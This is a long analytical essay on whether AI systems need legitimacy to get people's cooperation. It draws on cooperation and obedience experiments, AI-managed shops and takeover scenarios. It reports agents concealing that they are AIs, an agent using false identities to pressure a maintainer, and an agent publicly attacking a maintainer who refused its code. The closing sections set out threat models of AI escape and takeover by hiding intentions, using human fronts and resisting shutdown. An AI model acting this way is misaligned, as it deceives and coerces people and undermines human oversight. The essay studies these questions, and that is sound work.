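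This may help explain an odd result in the public goods game that Makovi and colleagues ran. Players who thought that only one or two of their three partners were machines contributed no less than players who thought all their partners were human. Each player in the mixed groups still believed that at least one other person would benefit. An AI system that asks for help on behalf of a hospital might therefore face little or no machine penalty, while one that asks for itself would have to give people some other reason to care.

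### What a bot gains by passing for human

If people cooperate less only because they know that their partner is a machine, a machine could do better by concealing what it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured this gain in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either another person or a learning program called S++. They told about half of the players the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

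People cooperated slightly more with the program (46% of the time) than with humans (41%), regardless of what they had been told about their partner. Pairs of humans defected more as the game went on, whereas the program kept cooperation steady by rewarding it, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing long runs of defection. But telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. People therefore cooperated more with a bot they thought was human than with a real human, but less with a bot they knew was a bot, until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

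The label made no clear difference in the first round, but a gap became clear in the second, even among people whose partner had just cooperated. The researchers also told 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this had no visible effect. The program may have reduced cooperation further, because it adjusts to what its partner does. More defections lowered its expectations and made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

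The ten-point gain came from people who were deceived about what their partner was. No version of the experiment revealed a partner's identity halfway through, so we don't know how much people would keep cooperating after finding out. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might agree in advance to let some machines pass as human in return for better results. People would have to agree to this as a general policy, because a machine that asked for permission in a particular conversation would reveal that it was a machine.

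### Habits that carry over to other people

Another way to keep a partner's behaviour constant is to make all the partners programs and tell some people that theirs is human. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, did this in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each person first played ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the person's last move.

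In the first experiment, people who thought they were playing a bot had about a third the odds of cooperating of those who thought they were playing a human (odds ratio 0.35). If 70% of people would cooperate with a supposed human, for example, about 45% would cooperate with a supposed bot. The gap widened over time when the partner always cooperated, which suggests that people were more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of this field, describes the underlying pattern as unequal obligation, meaning that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

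With partners that always defected, the label had the opposite effect. By the seventh round, people were cooperating more with a selfish bot than with a selfish human. They may have been trying to get a response from the program or have taken less offence at its behaviour. If they took less offence, a machine that demanded a minimum might lose less goodwill than the employers who did so in Falk and Kosfeld's game, although Harrell and Traeger did not test this.

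Everyone then played with a new partner who really was human. People who had started with a supposed bot were also less likely to cooperate with this person, with odds about half those of the others. In the first experiment, both people in each new pair came from the same condition, which probably enlarged the effect. The second experiment dropped this matching, and Harrell and Traeger report spillovers across the two experiments. People whose first partner had copied their moves also cooperated more with the next person than people whose first partner had chosen at random.

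A firm that put machines in charge of some tasks might therefore see less cooperation among its staff as well, and would miss this if it studied only how people treat the machines. But the new partnership lasted only minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

### Language models that said what they were

The machine partners in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) could talk as well as make moves, unlike the programs in the experiments above. In the study, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each choice, the two players exchanged two rounds of messages. Some students played with other students and the rest with agents built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans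 or "intelligent machines", while the others knew only that their partners could be either.

Each agent had one of three personas. The cooperative one aimed for the best joint result and almost always cooperated. The selfish one aimed for its own highest score and mostly defected. The fair one balanced its own interest against the shared interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

Among students who knew what their partners were, those playing with fair agents cooperated about as often as those playing with humans. Students cooperated less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less with selfish agents, by about one standard deviation. The main results were the same when students were not told. However, with about 144 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop in cooperation with fair agents of up to roughly a third of a standard deviation.

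The messages show that students still treated the fair agents differently from people. They agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with one another, but they also broke those agreements more often. The two differences roughly cancelled out, so the machine penalty disappeared from overall cooperation, but students still seem to have taken their promises to the agents less seriously.

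Wang and colleagues emphasize that the fair agents sometimes broke their promises, while the cooperative ones never did. Across all the agents, students cooperated most with those that broke promises occasionally. The researchers say that their findings are correlations, and agents that broke promises at different rates also had different personas and wrote different messages, so the results don't show that a machine should sometimes lie. A more likely explanation is that students felt safe exploiting an agent that would cooperate whatever they did, as Harrell and Traeger's participants seem to have done.

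After the game, students estimated how often others in their position had cooperated, and earned a cash bonus for accuracy. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates. Students' estimates predicted their own cooperation better than any of their opinions of the partner did. This resembles Levi's contingent consent. But the students answered after they had played, so some may have assumed that others behaved as they had.

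"Fair" here describes how an agent weighed two sets of points. It doesn't mean procedural justice, because these agents had no authority and made no decisions for anyone else. The results show that people will cooperate with a machine that pursues its own interests but also considers theirs, though we can't infer from this whether people would feel obliged to obey it.

The constant change of partners also makes the game a series of ten one-off interactions. No student could build a relationship with an agent, find out that it had cheated someone else or decide to stop dealing with it. According to Yasseri and colleagues, McKee and others found that people's impressions of an artificial partner's warmth and competence predicted whether they chose to keep dealing with it, even after accounting for how well it had performed.

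### Robots that give orders

Research on machine authority uses simpler machines than GPT-4 but gives them a more demanding role. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a version of Milgram's experiment with a humanoid robot as the experimenter for 20 people and a human professor for 20 others. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches, up to a supposed 150 volts. The other four refused at the seventh switch or later.

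With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The task may also have been too easy to reveal one. In a later study by the same laboratory, with a human professor, 90% of people went to 150 volts, so a human had little room to get more obedience than the robot. The Polish researchers also had to stop where Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out, so their robot never had to overcome much resistance.

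In 2013, a Canadian group tested obedience with boring work, which leaves more room for refusal. They asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from ten to 5,000, and pressed them to continue when they wanted to stop. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46% kept going for 80 minutes under a small, childlike robot, compared with 86% under a human. When the group later tried other machines, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a box that looked like a computer server, so the first robot's authority does not seem to have come from its human shape.

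The Polish team repeated the task with a robot called Pepper. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Maj, Grzyb and colleagues found that 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly under the robot, according to SWPS University, where the experiment took place. They renamed an average of 224 files at 82 seconds each, compared with 355 files at 23 seconds each under the human.

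Those averages can't all describe a typical participant, since someone who spent 82 seconds on each of 224 files would have needed five hours. A few people who almost stopped working probably raised the average time. The number of files is more reliable, and it fell by more than a third, whereas obedience fell by about a sixth. Some of the lost output must have come from people who gave up, but others seem to have stayed and made less effort, so in our terms the robot lost more cooperation than compliance.

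Even military cadets, who are used to taking orders, were less willing to follow a robot than a human. Haring and colleagues asked them to search blurred radar images for targets and had a coach urge them to continue when they wanted to stop. The cadets carried on for about 28 minutes with a human coach and for 8 to 11 minutes with a robot.

Robots may also lose influence when they control people's pay. In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a robot tried to persuade people to change their answers in tests of attention and memory. It was more persuasive when it acted as a fellow participant than when it acted as an authority that controlled rewards and penalties. This may be because people object to a machine being in charge of them, even if they will take its advice.

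### The robot or the university behind it

It isn't clear that anyone in the Polish experiments obeyed a robot the way the clerk obeys her manager. Participants had agreed to take part in a university study. Researchers had put the robot in the room, written what it said and decided what would count as disobedience. A participant could reasonably think the robot was passing on the researchers' instructions, just as the clerk thinks the dispatch screen passes on her employer's.

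Milgram's variations make this explanation plausible, since people obeyed an ordinary man far more when the experimenter had left him in charge. Yasseri and colleagues make the same argument about organisations, where a machine gains authority because managers delegate decisions to it and rules require employees to follow its output. The machine doesn't need to understand its role to have this authority.

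Some evidence suggests that the university setting doesn't fully explain why people obeyed the robot. In the study of prestige by Grzyb and colleagues, a university setting made no significant difference to how readily people obeyed a human. If prestige matters so little, it can't explain much of the obedience to the robot. But participants outside the university had still agreed to a session that somebody was running, and they may have felt bound by that agreement.

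A robot can get some obedience even when nobody has told people that it has any authority. Agrawal and Williams (2018) stationed a robot guard at the exit of a building, and about 60% of people did as it told them, though they may have assumed that the building's owner had put it there. Those who complied found it less aggressive than those who didn't, so trust may have mattered more than intimidation. Science in Poland also mentions research on evacuations in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. They presumably thought that it knew the way, which is a belief about its expertise, not its right to give orders.

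None of these studies tested a robot without human backing. A researcher could do so by having a robot announce halfway through a session that the university wanted to stop but that the robot wished to continue for its own purposes. If people kept renaming files, they would be obeying the robot itself. If they left, the 63% would mainly measure respect for the people running the experiment. The existing studies are therefore evidence about machines that act for an accepted authority, which is how most workplaces would use them.

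Passing an order through a robot then lowers the rate from 75% to 63%. The drop may be larger for other kinds of decision. Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for decisions about health care, criminal justice or morality, where they think a machine lacks the empathy to judge. They also describe an experiment by Cui and Yasseri in which people worked in teams under managers described as human or AI. People's opinions of their managers depended on whether they had received an award, and those who received none judged AI managers presented as female especially harshly.

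### Persuasion by AI

A machine that cannot give orders can still try to change what people want to do, for example by persuading them in an online conversation to give money to a charity.

The machine penalty might not much reduce donations when a machine asks people to give to a charity, because the money would go to the charity and not the machine. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people were much more willing to share through a machine when a human would benefit, but none of those machines tried to persuade anyone.

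Persuasion doesn't fit neatly under legitimacy, payment, deception or coercion. Someone who has heard a good case for a cause can give because she now believes in it, without thinking that the persuader had any right to her money. If the case was false, she has been deceived, but an honest persuader doesn't need a position of authority. Persuasion is therefore well suited to an AI system that has no such accepted position, as long as its goal is one that people can adopt as their own.

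A donation is also a single act, whereas a job involves repeated instructions. The warehouse manager doesn't have to convince the clerk each morning that the blue lorry should go first, because she accepts that he decides such things. If he relied on persuasion alone, he would have to make a new case for every instruction, even the dull ones for which there is little to say. An AI system could do this more easily than a person, since it can hold thousands of conversations at once. But the clerk would be free to disagree each time, and she might grow tired of the discussion while the system could still continue.

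## AI agents that have hired, managed or pressured people

In the laboratory, people worked for a robot for an afternoon at most. Since April 2026, an AI agent has managed the staff of a small shop in San Francisco. An AI agent is a program that can use email, a telephone line and a bank card to carry out tasks with little supervision. Other agents have advertised for people to run errands, and at least two have pressured people who obstructed them. Most of what we know about these cases comes from the companies and individuals involved. The cases can show that such behavior is possible, but not how often it happens.

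### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, opened Andon Market on 1 April. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. The company told Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, to open a shop and make a profit. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, think AI managers are coming anyway and say they would rather run one first, while watching everything it does.

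Luna chose the stock, set the prices and advertised for staff. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it held about 20 video interviews of five to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna as saying that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might put off good candidates. When one applicant said he couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

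Applicants who didn't ask gave up their time under a false belief about who was interviewing them, which is a small case of deceived compliance. The people Luna hired did learn that their manager was an AI, and at least one of them has worked at the shop since it opened. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues never revealed a partner's identity halfway through their game, so the shop adds a little evidence that people will keep working with an AI after finding out what it is.

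But the staff have a good reason to stay that has nothing to do with Luna, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the launch post, in which the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then added, "For now." According to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that relays a Bloomberg report, people at Andon Labs handle personnel matters, including what a worker should get when Luna cancels a shift.

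| Part of the manager's job | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Became the legal employer |
| Pay | Drew up and changed the rota | Guaranteed wages and settled pay for cancelled shifts |
| Discipline | Wrote a policy, gave warnings and arranged training | Reminded Luna of the policy |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Reviewed the recommendation and told the worker |

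An automatic system also alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, and calls the people Luna turns to for help "the Board". Luna can make most decisions without human input and still be supervised by the company. Most of the staff's instructions may well come from software, but a worker who follows them is in much the same position as the warehouse clerk who follows the dispatch screen.

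### Seventeen late shifts

One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs reported this on 14 August in a post called "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". Luna had written an employee handbook with attendance rules, but the handbook had disappeared from its memory. Luna only gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) retells the company's account of a worker's trip to buy snacks on the shop's card. Luna, the AI manager, approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

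Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. An Andon Labs staff member then told it that the worker had already had warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to dismiss the worker. Luna advised doing this in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

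The company believes that no AI boss had fired anybody before. It also conceded, in a passage quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that this was "a single event" in which it had to remind Luna to act. Even with that concession, "fired" is a generous word. Someone who keeps asking until the answer changes has helped to decide it. Andon Labs did replay the scenario on seven models, and it said that most of them would have done the same, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). So the recommendation was probably not a quirk of one version of Claude. (The company names the version as Opus 4.8, while The Next Web has Sonnet 4.6.)

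In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the employer fires the shirkers he catches. Luna could see late workers on its security cameras but hardly ever fired them. In July another employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue" and told them not to stress. Pay and the threat of dismissal gave nobody at Andon Market much reason to be on time, and Petersson himself thinks a human boss would have acted far sooner.

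Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes an employee who said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". He appears untroubled by his colleague's dismissal but worried that the shop was making no money. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* (2026) reports that other workers found it "nauseating and disgusting" to work under an AI manager. We can't tell from a few remarks to journalists what the staff think in general. But none of these workers sounds like someone who feels they ought to obey Luna, even though the first cared about the business.

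In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something at the shop while Luna, its AI manager, was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had given permission. The pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. We don't know whether the employee could have found another way to make the sale. Without authority to take payments, the employee may have been right not to try, but this meant the shop couldn't sell them anything until Luna was back online.

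Luna also can't yet earn enough to keep its staff. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and at that rate the money would run out in about eight more months. Judging by the headline repeated in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a visitor from SFGate found no customers in the store in September.

### The café with a Hall of Shame

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Business has been poor here too. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café made a little over $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left.

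In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company on how the baristas dealt with Mona, their AI manager. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with spoiling tomatoes, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame".

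The baristas acted much like the clerk who walks across the yard to mention a cracked pallet. They gave Mona information it needed and lacked, although they also wanted to avoid cleaning egg off an oven. Yet they mocked Mona in front of customers, which most employees wouldn't dare do to a human manager. It seems that people can cooperate with a business while having no respect for its manager. The story comes from the company, and a funny story is good publicity, so we can't tell how many other mistakes the staff let pass.

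People have also taken advantage of agents that had something to sell them. Andon Labs and Anthropic earlier put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and the staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's employees exploited Claudius for discounts much as Harrell and Traeger's participants exploited cooperative programs for points, though many of the employees were probably curious to see what Claudius would agree to.

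### Errands for sale

In early 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent can search for someone nearby, send instructions and pay in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some early offers, including $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, $5 for photographs of things an AI might find interesting, and a job collecting a parcel from a post office.

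Far more people wanted work than agents had work to give. The figures below come from the site or its founder, and nobody outside the site has checked them.

| When | People signed up | Agents or jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours | 10,000 | No figure |
| About the first week | More than 81,000 | About 80 agents |
| Soon afterwards | 164,457 | 81 agents and 11,009 jobs |
| Latest home page | More than 787,000 | No figure |

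The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives the second set of figures, and Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* gives the third. By the third, the site had about 2,000 people for every agent. Jobs paid between $1 and roughly $100. Even if all 11,009 jobs had each paid $100 to a single worker, the average per person signed up would have been less than $7.

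Having a profile also doesn't mean having work. Signing up takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything, but a June headline in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) announced that 700,000 employees were working for AI. The site's current home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives no total for jobs posted or finished. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) found early on that some jobs had attracted several applicants but still not been done. At least one user said in a February post that they had been paid. Reece Rogers tried to earn money on the site that month for the magazine WIRED but made nothing, and the jobs he pursued turned out to be publicity for AI start-ups.

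Rogers's experience leaves it unclear who was really hiring. Qazinform noticed that people still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks. A person who types "get somebody to hold a sign" into an agent is effectively the employer, because the agent is carrying out that person's request. RentAHuman seems to have found, or at least hopes, that people will be better customers than agents. Its early slogan was "Robots need your body", but its home page now invites customers to plan an advertising campaign, test a product or compare designs, and letting an agent choose the worker is only one option.

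More recent reports are broadly consistent with this. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (October 2026) describes the jobs as usually short. They are single acts, so they suit payment on delivery.

RentAHuman now holds the money until the buyer has looked at the proof and approved the work. This protects workers from a buyer who never had the money, but not from one who unfairly rejects the job. Workers may also be able to deceive buyers. If an agent orders a photograph of a shopfront, the worker may be able to send an old one, because the agent can't visit the shop to check.

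An agent can't legally be a party to any of these bargains, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can own money or be sued. The bargain can still be valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract without human review, and the contract binds whoever was using the program. A worker with a complaint therefore has to find that person. If a woman falls through a rotten floor while inspecting an empty house for an agent, she could try to claim against the agent's operator, the website or the owner of the house, and each might blame the others.

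She may also have to establish whether she was an employee or an independent contractor, which affects her protection. Financial Express found no mention of insurance or worker protection on the site. After the same accident at Andon Market, there would be less to establish, because the staff know which company employs them.

We don't know whether people need to accept an agent's right to direct them before they will take its money. Early evidence suggests they don't, since hundreds of thousands have offered to work for agents. We also don't know how many would do boring, risky or legally doubtful work for an employer they could not identify. Someone paid $100 to hold a sign can see exactly what she is being asked to do, but she would have to trust the buyer much more before signing a document on its behalf.

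### Maintainers who refused

Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and propose changes to. A few volunteers, called maintainers, decide which changes to accept. An AI agent therefore needs a maintainer's approval to get its code included, and it can't simply pay for that approval as it would pay for a photograph.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure one of these maintainers. The maintainer refused. Invented people can make a request look more popular than it is, or make it seem to come from someone who deserves more attention. But a maintainer can read the proposed code and reject it regardless of who sent it. False names are more useful against an accounts clerk, who mostly needs to check that an invoice comes from the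 usual supplier.

That protection is weaker when the pressure goes on for years. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts complained that he was too slow and needed help. He eventually shared control of the project, and Jia Tan hid a back door in the program, which an engineer found partly by luck. Investigators have generally assumed that people ran those accounts. The case shows that a tired volunteer may give in to pressure that another would resist, so a single refusal in August 2026 is weak evidence of how often such pressure would fail.

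In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular chart-drawing program matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent that did not pretend to be human. He did so because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent responded with a public blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh published his own account of the dispute. The code was not added to matplotlib, and the agent later posted an apology.

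The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to write the attack, a claim others can't easily check. But the operator had given the agent its instructions and a place to publish, and left it running without reading what it wrote. So it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the agent's pursuit of its task and how much from the character a person had written for it.

The attack was badly timed as coercion because Shambaugh had already refused. It could have worked only if he had given in to make it stop, or if other maintainers had heard about it and decided that rejecting an agent's code wasn't worth the trouble. But it might also have made those maintainers resentful and therefore less willing to accept an agent's code. An agent without a body can still hurt people by damaging their reputations, though a volunteer whose colleagues take his side has less to lose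 than one who works alone.

We also know about both recent attempts because the maintainers noticed them and refused. A maintainer who had been deceived would have accepted the code and thought no more about it. Refusals are therefore likely to be over-represented among the known cases.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Some people have campaigned hard on behalf of an AI system without pay. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had treated GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and they protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month, users organised again, with petitions and posts under the hashtag #keep4o, but the company retired it as planned.

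OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Most of them had to pay for a subscription to use it, rather than being paid a wage.

GPT-4o's influence over some users somewhat resembles Weber's charismatic authority, which depends on followers' devotion to someone's exceptional qualities. Campaigners described GPT-4o as warmer and more understanding than anything else they had used, and many refused to accept GPT-5 in its place. A new official inherits the obedience people gave the last one, but these users cared about one particular model, so OpenAI couldn't transfer their affection to GPT-5 by giving it the same job.

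But Weber was describing a kind of *authority*, and followers of a charismatic leader think it is their duty to do as he says. In this campaign, the users rather than GPT-4o decided what to demand, and they addressed their demands to OpenAI, which they recognised had the power to grant them. Customers have also campaigned for discontinued products that had no authority over them. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, public outcry brought the old one back in less than three months.

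That comparison makes the attachment sound more trivial than it was. GPT-4o could remember that someone's mother was ill and ask about her the next evening, which a drink can't do. French and Raven's list of kinds of power includes one that comes from admiration and a wish to be close to somebody, and it fits these users better than charisma or brand loyalty. People may do a great deal for a friend without thinking the friend has any right to give them orders. If GPT-4o had asked its most devoted users for a favour, some would probably have done it, and asking a favour may be enough when an agent needs a person to act only once.

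The campaigns can't show how far that would go, because the users were trying to keep something they already enjoyed. Evidence of charismatic authority would be people giving up money, time or friendships because the model told them to, believing they were obliged to, and continuing when it asked for something they didn't want to do. Weber also expected followers to leave a charismatic leader who disappointed them. We can't tell whether GPT-4o's users would have done so, because OpenAI withdrew the model while they were still devoted to it.

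## Arguments over whether an AI would need legitimacy

As far as anyone knows, none of the AI agents that have hired or pressured people was trying to take power. Several writers have asked what a far more capable system would need from people if it did try. Some think bribery and deception would be enough. Critics reply that even a very intelligent system gets little done unless institutions let it. Others warn that AI could make people's cooperation unnecessary by doing their jobs, including those of soldiers and police.

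### Someone to open the parcels

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how an AI without a body might start to act on the physical world. In his scenario, the AI designs tiny machines made of protein and orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories by email. It then finds one person online and gets them to mix the contents of the parcels by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprinted the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he counts social manipulation among the "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligent AI might have.

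The AI in this story needs one act from one person, who doesn't have to think it has any right to ask. To show more generally that an AI can do without legitimacy, the argument needs four premises:

1. An AI can get money without a body or a legal identity.
2. Enough people will help it because they want the money, believe a lie or are afraid.
3. It can hide its purpose for as long as it needs them.
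4. It will stop needing them before the money, lies and threats stop working.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a version of the argument that doesn't require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely. He estimates that training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run several hundred million copies for a year. Those copies would form a workforce 5–10% the size of the world's working-age population.

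The first premise looks fairly safe, since so many copies would be doing research, writing software and trading. The AI manager at Andon Market lost money, but Karnofsky is writing about much more capable systems. What they could earn is still easy to exaggerate, because the millionth copy to search for underpriced shares would find few left. Money is also useful only while other people accept it. A bank can freeze an account if it suspects that an AI controls it. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but a firm that sells generators can still refuse the AI's order.

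The second and third premises are harder to satisfy together. Many people have offered to run errands for software on RentAHuman, but most of those errands are harmless. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would agree to a suspicious request. An AI that asked 5,000 people would have a better than 99% chance of finding a helper, but if one in 100 reported the request, about 50 people would report it. To avoid this, the AI would have to make the request look innocent, so it would need to deceive people even when paying them.

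Karnofsky adds that AIs could make genuine promises to treat their helpers well once they are in charge. The AIs would then have the same problem as the dictator with his commanders, because they would have to pay their helpers just when they had stopped needing them. A helper who thinks the AIs have a 10% chance of winning, and a 10% chance of keeping their word if they do, should value a promise of £1 million at £10,000.

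He also suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that people would officially own the AIs' headquarters. Suppose one ally sets up a company whose electricians and drivers get ordinary wages and take orders from a human director. They accept the company's right to direct them, as the warehouse clerk accepts her manager's, and nothing they do looks odd. The company might last for years, as Madoff's did.

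Here the AI is using the director's legitimacy without having won any of its own. This seems to me the most convincing version of the pay-or-trick argument, and it depends on people continuing to accept somebody's authority. If the electricians found out what they were building, the director's position would no longer be much use to the AI.

### How long the AI needs its helpers

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs only a few hours of human help because its protein machines do everything afterwards. If such machines are impossible, or take years of laboratory work to develop, the AI needs factories and people to work in them. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't rely on exotic technology, so his AIs depend on people for longer.

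In the scenario he thinks most likely, companies create huge numbers of AIs and put them in charge of robots and perhaps weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well until they can win. People help them for years, but think they are working for their own employers. During this time, the AIs don't need people to accept them as rulers, but they do need to hide their intentions.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to revolutionaries who avoid doomed attacks and wait until they can act together. The AIs would face the coordination problem that Przeworski described among members of a ruling group, since their owners could shut down any AI that moved alone. Copies of the same model might coordinate more easily than human plotters, because each could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. Coordinating would be harder if their developers had trained some of them to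 report the rest.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tells a story about an AI called Sable that makes money online and gets people to work for it without knowing whom they are helping. Sable can't do without humanity until robots can replace the people who run the factories and power stations.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a prediction. They compare humanity to a novice playing a strong chess program, who can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But a chess program doesn't depend on its opponent for anything, whereas Sable depends on people turning up for work, so they could resist by refusing to work if they found out in time.

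### What an AI can't do by thinking harder

In 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that an AI could not make itself vastly more powerful just by improving its own intelligence. In a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and says that our environment, not our brain, now limits what we can do. If he is right, a more intelligent AI would soon have to wait for experiments, deliveries and permission, as people do.

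Chollet criticised the idea that intelligence gives its owner an almost supernatural power to shape its surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that such a power describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic by the standards of 1517.

Both comparisons partly support Chollet. One person alone in a forest has little power over chimpanzees, and humans gained their advantage through tools and knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) uses *techne* to mean the broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. Techne has grown enormously while human intelligence has barely changed. But an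 AI could start with most of what people have written down and use the tools they have already built.

Yudkowsky also pointed to how quickly programs had improved at the board game Go. They could improve that quickly by playing against themselves, because a computer can simulate the whole game. But an AI that needed a new factory would have to wait for builders and planning officials, however fast it could think.

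### Access and acceptance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability and power (the ability to change one's surroundings), and deny that a "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. A guide to the essay, published that September in their newsletter of the same name, argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that the limits *should* be external, so the claim is partly a recommendation.

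This is a good argument that an AI needs *access*, such as a bank account, a laboratory that takes its orders or a login to the power grid, but it doesn't prove that anybody must accept the AI as an authority. A burglar with a copied key has access to a house, though nobody thinks he has a right to be there. Firms also give programs access for their own reasons, as the warehouse does with its dispatch system.

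The difference would show if the warehouse's owners told the clerk to switch the dispatch system off and the system told her to leave it on. If she obeyed the owners, the system would also lose its access. To stop her from switching it off, the system would need her to prefer its orders to the owners', or it would need something to offer her or threaten her with.

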